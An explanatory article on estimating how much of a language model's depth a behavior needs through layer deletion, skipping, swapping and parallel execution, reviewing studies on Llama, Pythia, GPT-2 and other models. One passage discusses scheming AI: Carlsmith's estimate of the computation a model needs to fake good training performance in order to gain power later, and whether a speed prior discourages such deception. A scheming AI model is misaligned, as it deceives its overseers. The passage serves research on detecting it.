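# Layer Deletion and Layer Skipping as Estimates of the Depth a Behavior Needs

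## Why the number of layers a model runs is not the number a behavior needs

Layer deletion and layer skipping are ways to estimate how much of a language model's depth a behavior depends on. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers in order, and the model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers remove some layers, or bypass them for some tokens, and check whether the model still does what they are studying, such as naming a capital city or adding two numbers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from models that had between 32 and 80 of them.

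### Layers and the residual stream

A layer is one transformer block. It has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token position separately. The layer adds the output of both parts to a running vector, called the residual stream, and does not replace it. In the models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the attention part runs first, on a normalized copy of this vector, and the feed-forward part then runs on a normalized copy of the updated vector. Other designs run the two parts in parallel.

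Write x(ℓ) for the vector that layer ℓ receives, x(1) for the embedding (the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start), and f_ℓ for everything that layer ℓ computes. Then

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

The notation leaves out that f_ℓ also depends, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions. For a model with L layers, repeated substitution gives

x(L+1) = x(1) + f_1(x(1)) + f_2(x(2)) + … + f_L(x(L))

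so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. The model normalizes this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary.

Since every layer works on a vector of the same length, the logit lens can apply that last step early, to x(ℓ) for some layer in the middle, to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

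The output can be written as a sum, but its terms depend on one another because each layer's input x(ℓ) already contains what all the earlier layers added. Dropping one term would hardly matter if the terms were many and independent. Instead, if layer 5 is removed, layer 6 receives x(5) instead of x(6), which changes its contribution and every later one. Gromov and colleagues expect this mismatch to do great damage in general, and little damage only where the vector changes slowly from one layer to the next.

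### Executed depth and needed depth

The executed depth of a model is the number of layers it runs on a token. In a standard transformer, the architecture fixes this number. The model runs as many layers to predict "York" after "New" as to predict the last digit of a long multiplication. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues note in *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) that such models spread their computation uniformly over the text. A reasoning model that writes out its intermediate steps gets more computation by producing more tokens, but each token still passes through the same layers.

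Some transformers do not run every token through each layer exactly once. Raposo and colleagues built one in which a router picks which tokens each layer processes. A looped transformer sends tokens through the same group of layers several times, and Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reported that OpenAI uses this method in part of its Astra model. The number of layers a model runs may carry some information about difficulty if the model can vary it from token to token, but not if it is fixed. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes models that came to use more computation on more complex tasks without any training signal for difficulty.

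Needed depth is the smallest number of layers with which a given behavior still occurs, under stated rules for removing layers and repairing the model afterwards. An ordinary run includes every layer, so it does not show whether the behavior would still occur with fewer.

Measurements on the intact model can suggest which layers to examine, but they don't measure how many layers a behavior needs. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the logit lens to define effective depth, meaning how far into the network layers still do useful work. One version is the layer where the divergence between the early prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum. Another is the layer where the overlap between the two predictions' five most likely tokens first exceeds 0.3. Both versions locate the point where the answer becomes readable, but they don't show whether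 the model could have reached that point with half the layers.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares the residual stream at all pairs of layers and condenses the similarities into one number. For a model with L layers, the number would be L if the states were all unrelated and 1 if they were all alike. It was between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers. Each state contains the sum of everything before it, so neighboring states resemble each other whatever the layers do. Even if every layer added something wholly unrelated to the rest, the formula would give 2L/(L+1), which is always below 2. So these low values don't show that the models use only about two layers, and Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading them that way. Finding out whether a behavior needs a layer requires intervening on that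 layer.

Part of the interest in such estimates comes from a debate about deceptive AI. A training process has a speed prior if it favors programs that use less computation. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that such a bias may help keep training from selecting deceptive programs, because they must use computation to plan their deception. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) roughly estimates how much computation this might take. He supposes a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps per input, in which a scheming model (one that performs well in training as a means to power later) needs at least ten steps to work out that it should perform well. That is about 0.1% of the computation, or one layer in a thousand. A model with a fixed number of layers saves no time by skipping this reasoning, so the disadvantage is that those steps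 could have been used for the rewarded task. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and notes that the reasoning might run in parallel with useful work, and that a difference this small could be lost in the noise of training. Testing this kind of argument in a real network requires a measure of how much computation one behavior needs, and needed depth is a candidate.

### The interventions

Deleting layer k means setting x(k+1) = x(k) for all tokens, so the layer's input passes unchanged to the next layer. Skipping does the same, but only for chosen inputs or token positions. For example, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer over the first part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Swapping reverses the order of two adjacent layers, so layer k+1 runs first, on x(k), and layer k runs on the result.

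These operations leave the weights of the remaining layers unchanged, but they can be followed by healing, a short fine-tuning run that lets those layers adapt to inputs they did not receive in training. Gromov and colleagues used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text for healing. A set of remaining layers is a sufficient subset if the behavior still occurs with it.

Healing a model after deleting layers changes what the experiment measures. Without healing, the experiment tests whether the existing weights can produce the behavior with fewer layers. Healing changes the weights, so the experiment then tests whether a nearby set of weights can produce the behavior, and some of the ability may have come from the healing itself. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question, how to measure the depth of the function that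 a network computes. It does not count a shallower model as a representation of that function merely because the model matches the original's benchmark scores. By that standard, a healed model with the same score is a different model, and its layer count applies only to itself. The objection has less force for someone who only wants to know whether a model with fewer layers can do the task.

"Still occurs" also needs a definition. The layer count is meaningless until an experimenter fixes the prompts, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and a stricter pass mark can raise the count but not lower it.

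### Which layers, how many, and how many in a row

Someone who asks how deep a behavior is may want to know which layers matter to it, how many layers suffice for it, or how many have to run one after another. These questions can have different answers even in a very small model.

A toy model has four layers and a residual stream with four entries, u, p, q and r. Entry u holds the input, which is 1, and the other entries start at 0. Each layer reads u and adds 1 to one other entry. Layer 1 adds to p, layers 2 and 3 both add to q, and layer 4 adds to r. The model answers correctly if p, q and r are all at least 1.

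| Layers deleted | p | q | r | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Deleting layers one at a time shows that only layers 1 and 4 are individually necessary, but the behavior also needs either layer 2 or layer 3. Deleting just one of those two leaves the behavior intact, while deleting both destroys it. The smallest sufficient subsets are {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, so the needed depth is three. Since no layer uses another layer's output, all of them could run at the same time on the embedding, and the number of layers that must run in sequence is one.

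Philosophers of causation have long known about the problem that layers 2 and 3 pose. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller also cautions against overrating the problem, because components of large models that push toward the same output usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He knew of no confirmed case of components as fully redundant as the two rocks. In the toy model, too, removing layer 2 lowers q from 2 to 1, a loss that an experimenter who recorded only right and wrong answers would miss. Researchers had already found a different pattern in language models, a form of self-repair in which a backup component takes over only once the main one is gone.

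Deletion can reveal little about order, as a small change to the toy model shows. Suppose layer 4 reads q instead of u, and adds 1 to r only if q is at least 1. Layer 4 must now run after layer 2 or layer 3, so two layers must run in sequence. Yet all sixteen subsets of layers pass or fail as before. Swapping two adjacent layers doesn't expose the difference either, because at least one of the redundant layers, 2 and 3, still runs before layer 4. The difference appears only when layer 4 runs before both of them.

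Complexity theory has an exact counterpart to the number of steps that must follow one another. A circuit's depth is the number of elementary operations on its longest path from input to output, and a function's circuit depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply this measure to neural networks. They limit the circuit's size because a giant lookup table could otherwise compute anything in a few steps. They prefer this measure to counting layers partly because there is no settled definition of a layer. Normalization, for example, could count as a separate layer.

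A transformer layer is a coarse unit for measuring depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the serial depth of a standard transformer at roughly L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, and S is the length of the text in tokens. For a width of 4,096 and a text of 8,192 tokens, this gives 78 elementary steps per layer. A short piece of reasoning could therefore fit inside one layer, and removing whole layers would not show how many steps it takes.

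### What a success and a failure establish

If a 32-layer model still shows a behavior with only twelve of its layers, the behavior needs at most twelve layers in a row under the rules of that experiment. This upper bound applies to the inputs the experimenter tried and the pass mark they set. Guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a low pass mark can make a ruined model look sufficient.

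A failed deletion gives no lower bound on the number of layers a task requires. Deleting a different set of layers of the same size might have preserved the behavior. The remaining layers may be able to do the task and fail only because they received unfamiliar input, in which case healing could restore the behavior. A network with different weights might also do the same task in far fewer layers.

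Establishing a lower bound on the number of layers a behavior needs, even for one model and without healing, would require testing every smaller subset of layers and finding that each one fails. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion subsets. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds a set one component at a time and keeps the best choice at each step. This can find a small sufficient subset but cannot prove that no smaller one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face the same problem. Any circuit that computes the network's function gives an upper bound on its depth, but finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is 11,662 steps at the maximum text length, and the true minimum could be much lower.

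## Deleting and reordering layers without retraining

The most direct experiment removes one layer at a time, changes nothing else, and records how much worse the predictions get. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran it on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Earlier research had shown that residual networks for classifying images still work after losing a single layer, but Belrose and colleagues knew of no one who had repeated the test on a transformer. The results are in an appendix because the paper is mainly about the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer.

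Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any one of the other 31 barely changed how well the model predicted text from the Pile, a large public collection of writing and code.

### One layer or one pair at a time

In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2025) tested many more models and also swapped layers. They deleted each layer and swapped each adjacent pair, one at a time and without fine-tuning, and averaged the effect of each change over a million tokens of the Pile. Their original experiments used OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia, and Microsoft's Phi model families. The newest version of the paper adds Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, for a total of sixteen models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

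They used three measures to compare the altered model with the intact one. The first, KL divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are. If p(v) is the intact model's probability for token v and q(v) is the altered model's, the usual form is

KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the models agree on every token's probability. Another measure is how often both models rank the same token first. The last is the change in entropy, −Σ q(v) · ln q(v), which rises when a model spreads its probability over more tokens.

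These measures can disagree. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models rank "Paris" first, but the KL divergence is 0.23 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.67.

The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and this range stayed the same when Lad and colleagues added the newer models. The range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting that layer or swapping it with the second made the predictions collapse.

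Lad and colleagues found that changes to the final layers were among the most damaging, but Belrose and colleagues saw almost no effect from deleting the last layer of Pythia 6.9B. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. Average loss can stay nearly constant while many individual predictions change, because some correct tokens become more likely and others less. Belrose and colleagues also plotted all the losses on one chart, and a scale that fits the first layer's loss can make smaller increases hard to see.

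Even 95% agreement on the top token is less reassuring for a behavior that takes many tokens. If a deletion changes one top token in twenty, and the changes are independent, a twenty-token answer stays unchanged only about 36% of the time. Many of those changes would be harmless, such as swapping synonyms, but a changed digit in a calculation would not be.

The amount of computation in a single layer also varies between models. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B have about the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24. When Lad and colleagues compared layer outputs before and after swaps, the results varied more smoothly with depth in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that more layers allow smaller, more gradual changes, though differences in training may also play a part. A behavior that needs ten layers in GPT-2 XL might need five in Pythia 1.4B.

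### Changing many middle layers at once

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried six ways of altering a run of middle layers, widening the run step by step but leaving the first and last few layers in place. The title compares the layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to a canvas and pass it on. The main model was Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. The table lists the six alterations from least to most harmful by median score across the benchmarks.

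| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All run on the same input, and their average output goes through them again, three times in total |
| Random order | They run one after another in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reversed order | They run one after another from last to first |
| Parallel | All run once on the same input, and their average output goes to the later layers |
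| Skip | None of them run |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the central layer replace all of them |

Misplacing a layer was therefore better than removing it. Shuffling the layers may do less harm than reversing them because only shuffling leaves some pairs in their original order.

The poor result for copies of the central layer suggests that the middle layers do different things, although they can function on one another's inputs. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating one layer pushed the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive. Some of the damage may therefore come from the repetition itself rather than from losing what the other layers do.

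The benchmarks were ARC (science exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and GSM8K (school math word problems). Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on ARC and GSM8K and more slowly on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

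One GSM8K problem, for example, asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With about five middle layers run in parallel, Llama 2 7B set up the right multiplications but calculated 16.50 times 3 as 50.50 and 42 times 3 as 142. It gave a total of 192.50 instead of 243. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks about meaning do.

The scoring may exaggerate this difference. The model fails a GSM8K question if it gets one digit wrong anywhere in a chain of calculations, while on HellaSwag and WinoGrande it only has to prefer one given option over another. But ARC is also multiple choice, and its scores fell quickly too, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

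Llama 2 models of different sizes, with 32, 40 and 80 layers, lost performance at similar rates when Sun and colleagues skipped the same share of their layers. Mistral 7B, which has a similar design, behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. The study also includes BERT-Large, an older model that fills in missing words, but the standard evaluation for BERT-Large involves fine-tuning, so most of its results don't show what the original weights can do.

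All the models in these deletion and reordering experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The main finding about single layers also holds for the newest ones, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Deleting or swapping a layer does much less harm in the middle of the network than at the ends. The results for reversing and shuffling long runs of layers come from the older models.

### From swaps to serial steps

The reason a swap is informative becomes clearer when the operations on two adjacent layers are written out. If x is the vector that layer k receives, the vector that leaves the pair is

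| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal order | x + f_k(x) + f_{k+1}(x + f_k(x)) |
| Layer k deleted | x + f_{k+1}(x) |
| Layers swapped | x + f_{k+1}(x) + f_k(x + f_{k+1}(x)) |
| Layers in parallel | x + f_k(x) + f_{k+1}(x) |

Deleting a layer removes its contribution entirely. Swapping two layers keeps both contributions, but each layer computes its own from an input it did not receive in training. Lad and colleagues found that swaps hurt performance less than deletions, which suggests that a layer's contribution often remains useful when the layer runs slightly out of place.

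Suppose layer k+1 would add the same thing whether or not layer k had run. The last term in the first row is then f_{k+1}(x), and the parallel result equals the normal one. The two layers could run at the same time, so they count as two layers but only one serial step. If layer k is also unaffected by layer k+1, swapping them changes nothing. Tolerance of swaps therefore suggests that a layer count can exceed the number of steps that must run in sequence.

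Layers can also tolerate a swap because they do the same job. Suppose the residual stream is a single number x that starts at 0 and should reach 1, and each of two layers adds 1 − x. Whichever runs first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the order doesn't matter. If they run in parallel, both receive 0 as input and add 1, so the result is 2. The layer that runs second therefore depends on the output of the first, but swapping them doesn't reveal this.

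Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, compared what the layers added before and after the swap, and found signs of both patterns. Most components added much the same thing in their new position, as independent layers would. But in roughly the first half of the network, a feed-forward component that ran one place early often added something closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. Overlapping corrections by neighboring layers would produce this result.

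Running layers in parallel is therefore a more direct test. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 2 7B, both with long stretches of layers and with successive pairs, where each pair passes its combined output to the next. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Layers in sequence | Perplexity |
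|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 shuffled | 32 | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 23 | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 19 | 9.1 |

Pairs allowed far more of the network to run in parallel for about the same loss, and groups of three worked less well. The drop in quality still isn't negligible, because a rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 means that the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about a third (geometric mean). For a practical version on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, Calvo González and colleagues report 95 to 99% of the original accuracy and text generation about 1.2 times as fast.

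They define effective depth as the shortest depth that can use a model's existing representations without a significant loss of performance. By that definition, 19 is an upper bound on the effective depth of Llama 2 7B, if a perplexity of 9.1 is acceptable. It is not an estimate of the depth needed, because all 32 layers still run and contribute. When they removed consecutive layers instead, perplexity rose much sooner.

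Even when every adjacent pair of layers can run in parallel, longer runs of layers may still depend on one another. In a 32-layer model where each layer used only what the layer two places before it added, every adjacent pair could run in parallel without error, but the sixteen odd-numbered layers would still have to run in sequence.

The parallel experiments of Sun and colleagues are harder to interpret because they averaged the layers' outputs. For M layers, this gives x + (1/M) · Σ f_i(x), so each layer contributes only 1/M of its usual amount, whereas Calvo González and colleagues add the contributions at full strength. The averaging may be one reason Sun and colleagues' parallel variant did worse than reversing the layer order.

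It also complicates the result for looping. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, and they suggest that looping helps because some layers contribute only after another layer has supplied the right input. But each extra round also adds back some of the strength that averaging removed, and restoring all of it would take about as many rounds as there are parallel layers. The same pattern could therefore appear even if no layer used another's output.

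*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) takes the Painters experiments as a sign that some computation now done in strict sequence may be more exchangeable than the architecture implies. A later line of work measures the dependence between layers directly. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, delete layers separately and together to isolate what a set of layers computes only in combination. For two layers, i and j, the calculation is

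(all layers) − (without i) − (without j) + (without both)

where each term is the model's output. If the layers simply add separate contributions, the result is zero. If layer j adds 1 only when layer i has run, and nothing else contributes, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Kim and Lim applied this method to published training checkpoints of three open model families, Pythia, OLMo and Amber. For every size of layer set they measured, the joint component grew during training relative to what the layers add to the residual stream. So pretraining makes layers rely on one another more. The tolerance of swaps and parallel execution is compatible with partial dependence, in which losing the joint component makes predictions worse without ruining them, but it can't mean that trained layers are independent.

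### Why single deletions don't add up

A profile of single deletions doesn't show how many layers can be deleted together, as the toy model's two redundant layers illustrate. In Pythia 6.9B, 31 of the 32 layers, all but the first, were individually dispensable, but this doesn't mean that the first layer alone is enough. Although its profile was nearly flat, Pythia also tolerated changes to long runs of middle layers less well than Llama 2 7B did.

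A profile can also overstate a layer's importance. Suppose one layer adds a value that distorts the prediction and the next layer subtracts it. Deleting either layer alone does damage, so a profile would mark both as important, even though deleting both is harmless.

Testing pairs would catch both of these cases, and a 32-layer model has only 496 pairs. But a pair test can miss a job that three layers share. To avoid testing every subset, Calvo González and colleagues tested only runs of consecutive layers, reasoning that unimportant layers tend to be near one another. Their method can't find a set of removable layers scattered through the network.

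Averaging over ordinary text can also hide a layer's importance to a particular behavior. For example, the Pile contains relatively few tokens that require multiplication to predict, so a layer that matters a lot for multiplication but little for anything else could look dispensable in the profiles from both Belrose and colleagues and Lad and colleagues.

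## Stages of processing from first layer to last

Deleting or swapping layers does the most harm near the beginning and end of the network. Lad and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing the network into four successive stages. Part of their evidence comes from deletion, but most comes from examining the intact network.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Combine neighboring tokens into words and names | Deletion is ruinous at the first layer, and attention leans toward nearby tokens |
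| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Work out properties such as a word's meaning in context | Classifiers can read more from each layer, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the next token |
| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | The logit lens approaches the final prediction, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
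| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become more common than neurons that promote them |

### Detokenization and the first layer

Tokenizers often split words, so a model may have to work out that "po" followed by "or" means "poor". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term detokenization to Elhage and colleagues, who used it in 2022 for how a model's first layers map such pieces to a meaning. Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens is highest in early layers and shrinks with depth. They also found an early attention head in Pythia 2.8B that links the last piece of a word most strongly to its first piece.

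Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether the result matters. To test this, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector for the whole word. It did when "poor" was split into "po" and "or", but much less when "error" was split into "err" and "or". Copying the second layer's attention output from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, measured by how closely each resembled the successful word. The second layer's feed-forward part combines this attention output with the piece already at that position. Copying the whole residual stream closed 80% of the gap after three layers for words in two pieces, and after seven layers for words in six.

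Llama 2 7B first combines the pieces of a word in its second layer, so combining them can't be why deleting the first layer ruins the model. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. It converts each token's vector into the form that later layers use, and they describe its output as depending only on the current token.

If the first layer's output depended only on the current token, someone could compute it once for every token in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. The model would then run one layer fewer and make the same predictions, even though deleting that layer makes it look indispensable. The description is probably only approximate. According to Busigin and Pinter, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* found structure that supports detokenization in GPT-2's first-layer attention.

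### From features to a prediction

To study the feature engineering stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a single layer's output. The task was to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. Even the best probes scored only a little over 60%, where guessing gets 50%. Lad and colleagues also cite earlier editing and patching experiments that located factual knowledge in the feed-forward parts of middle layers. Up to about the middle of the network, the logit lens gave predictions spread thinly over the vocabulary.

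From around the middle layers, the logit lens's predictions become more certain and move toward the model's final prediction. Lad and colleagues link this change to individual neurons. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, w_out, to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying w_out by the model's output matrix W_U gives one number per token, roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. Prediction neurons have numbers near zero for most tokens and strongly positive numbers for a few, while suppression neurons have strongly negative numbers for a few.

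Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and become more common in later layers, until suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. At their most common, neurons of one type make up about 3% of a layer in the GPT-2 models, 10% in Pythia and more than 20% in Phi. These counts come from the weights alone, so they show what the neurons would do if active but not whether any prediction depends on them.

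Some of the evidence for residual sharpening comes from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain, and repeats at about 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Extra sharpening would explain these results, but so would repeating any other computation that the late layers perform in small steps.

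Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages. The stages also describe averages, and individual tokens may follow other paths. Deletion alone separates a fragile start from a robust middle and, in many models, a fragile end. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies inside the robust middle, so the evidence for it comes from probes, the logit lens and neuron counts.

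### Guessing, mixing and compressing

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) propose that early layers produce rough predictions and later layers refine them. They applied the tuned lens to four models. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent in the language more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions.

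This seems to conflict with the claim that early layers make little progress toward the next token, but the two groups used different lenses. When Gupta and colleagues tried the logit lens, rarer tokens dominated the early readings, which they attribute to that lens's inability to decode early layers. The tuned lens, however, is trained to match the final prediction, so if a layer holds little information about the next token, the lens does best by favoring common tokens. The common tokens in the early readings may therefore come from the lens rather than the layer. As a partial check, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence, and "the" was still the second most common early reading.

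They also found large differences between individual tokens. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of three-token answers to factual questions emerged at around layer 27 and the third at around layer 12. A single boundary between building features and predicting tokens would not fit all of these cases.

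In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question with options A to D and replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it at a later one. This is good evidence that the model settles on a set of possible answers partway through its layers, although the tuned lens did not correctly predict where this change happens in Llama 3 8B.

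*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different division, in which information mixes broadly across tokens in roughly the first 20% of layers, the representation is compressed until about 85% of the way through the network, and the remaining layers refine the prediction. The middle phase begins when the vector at the first token becomes far longer, often by a factor of a thousand or more. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to that token, which contributes almost nothing to their output, so these heads are nearly idle.

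Compression here means low entropy in the matrix whose rows are the vectors for all tokens. If the matrix has singular values σ_j, and p_j = σ_j² / Σσ², the entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j, which is low when one direction dominates the matrix. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, the bound that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive gives p_1 of at least 0.9999 and an entropy of at most about 0.002 bits, whatever the other 100 vectors contain. Low entropy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has simplified what it represents about the other tokens.

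Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by removing the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention heads no longer concentrated on the first token. Deleting the whole first layer would also remove this output, so losing the enormous vector may be another reason early deletions do so much damage.

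All three accounts end with refinement of the prediction, but they differ on attention. Lad and colleagues describe early attention as local and later attention as less so, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe it as broad at first and sharply local at the end. This is partly because they measure attention differently. Attention spread over a hundred tokens can still give the nearest five more than an even share, and some of the sharp late heads attend to the current token, which a count of attention to previous tokens leaves out. The three-phase account also has no boundary that matches the change Lad and colleagues place near the midpoint, although in that study answers to multiple-choice questions did improve starting at about 40 to 60% of the depth.

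Only the four-stage account uses whole-layer deletion as evidence, mainly for its first stage. The other accounts use readouts, attention patterns and smaller interventions. Layer-skipping experiments provide separate evidence that processing changes midway through the network.

### Differences between model families

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis about all language models, and the fragility of the first layers comes closest to holding for all of them. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed each layer in turn and measured the increase in loss. In transformers, the important layers were near the input, often with a large spike at the first layer, and this held for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. In Mamba-style models, which carry a running state through the text instead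 of using attention, the important layers were at both ends of the network.

The fragile region can be very narrow, so "early" is too broad a description of the layers that every behavior needs. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that removing either of the first two layers of Llama 2 7B was catastrophic, while 21 of the 31 layers tested could be removed individually with a rise in perplexity of less than 0.5. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that some early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B can be removed with little effect. *TELL-TALE* (2025) found that a Llama model did better on a set of hard math problems without one of its first few layers.

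Models differ more in how fragile their last layers are. Swapping the last two layers ruins some models' predictions but leaves GPT-2's largely intact. In Mistral, the layers that can be removed with the least damage are in the last third of the network, according to *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*. But removing layers from the very end raised perplexity to 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in a Qwen model.

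The length of the first stage also depends on the model's design. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps of detokenization in twelve models from eight families. Detokenization took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens. It took five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. Yet in GPT-2, as in other families, deleting a single layer is catastrophic mainly when it is the first. Deleting layers one at a time can therefore show little effect on a process that is spread over several layers.

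Other design choices change the later stages. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found mixing, compression and refinement phases in a standard transformer. It found no clear compression phase in models with gated attention, which can scale down the output of attention directly, so a language model can evidently work without that phase.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for stages of processing in looped models, which run some of their layers repeatedly. In ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones, the layers before and after the loop handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. Ouro, which was looped from the start of training, went through a pattern of stages like that of Llama models in each round. Huginn, another looped model,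 matched no ordinary model they knew of, which they attribute to its repeated normalization of the residual stream.

Most of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss a report that Anthropic's Claude has a distinctive set of representations in a band of intermediate layers. This is consistent with specialized middle layers, but it isn't a test of the four stages.

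### Entry and exit layers as a shared cost

Every behavior of a language model starts from tokens and ends in a prediction of the next one. If converting tokens into usable features takes e layers, and converting features into a prediction takes x layers, a simple estimate of the needed depth is

needed depth = e + b + x

where b is the number of layers that the behavior itself requires. Take a model with e = 3 and x = 2. Naming a capital might require two further layers and adding two numbers four, for totals of seven and nine. Deleting an entry layer would break both behaviors, along with everything else the model does, so the failure would reveal nothing specific about either.

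Models for tabular data offer some support for this idea. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that the first layer was highly sensitive to skipping in most of these models. The exceptions, TabICL and LimiX-2M, produce strong features before the first transformer layer, so that layer has less conversion to do.

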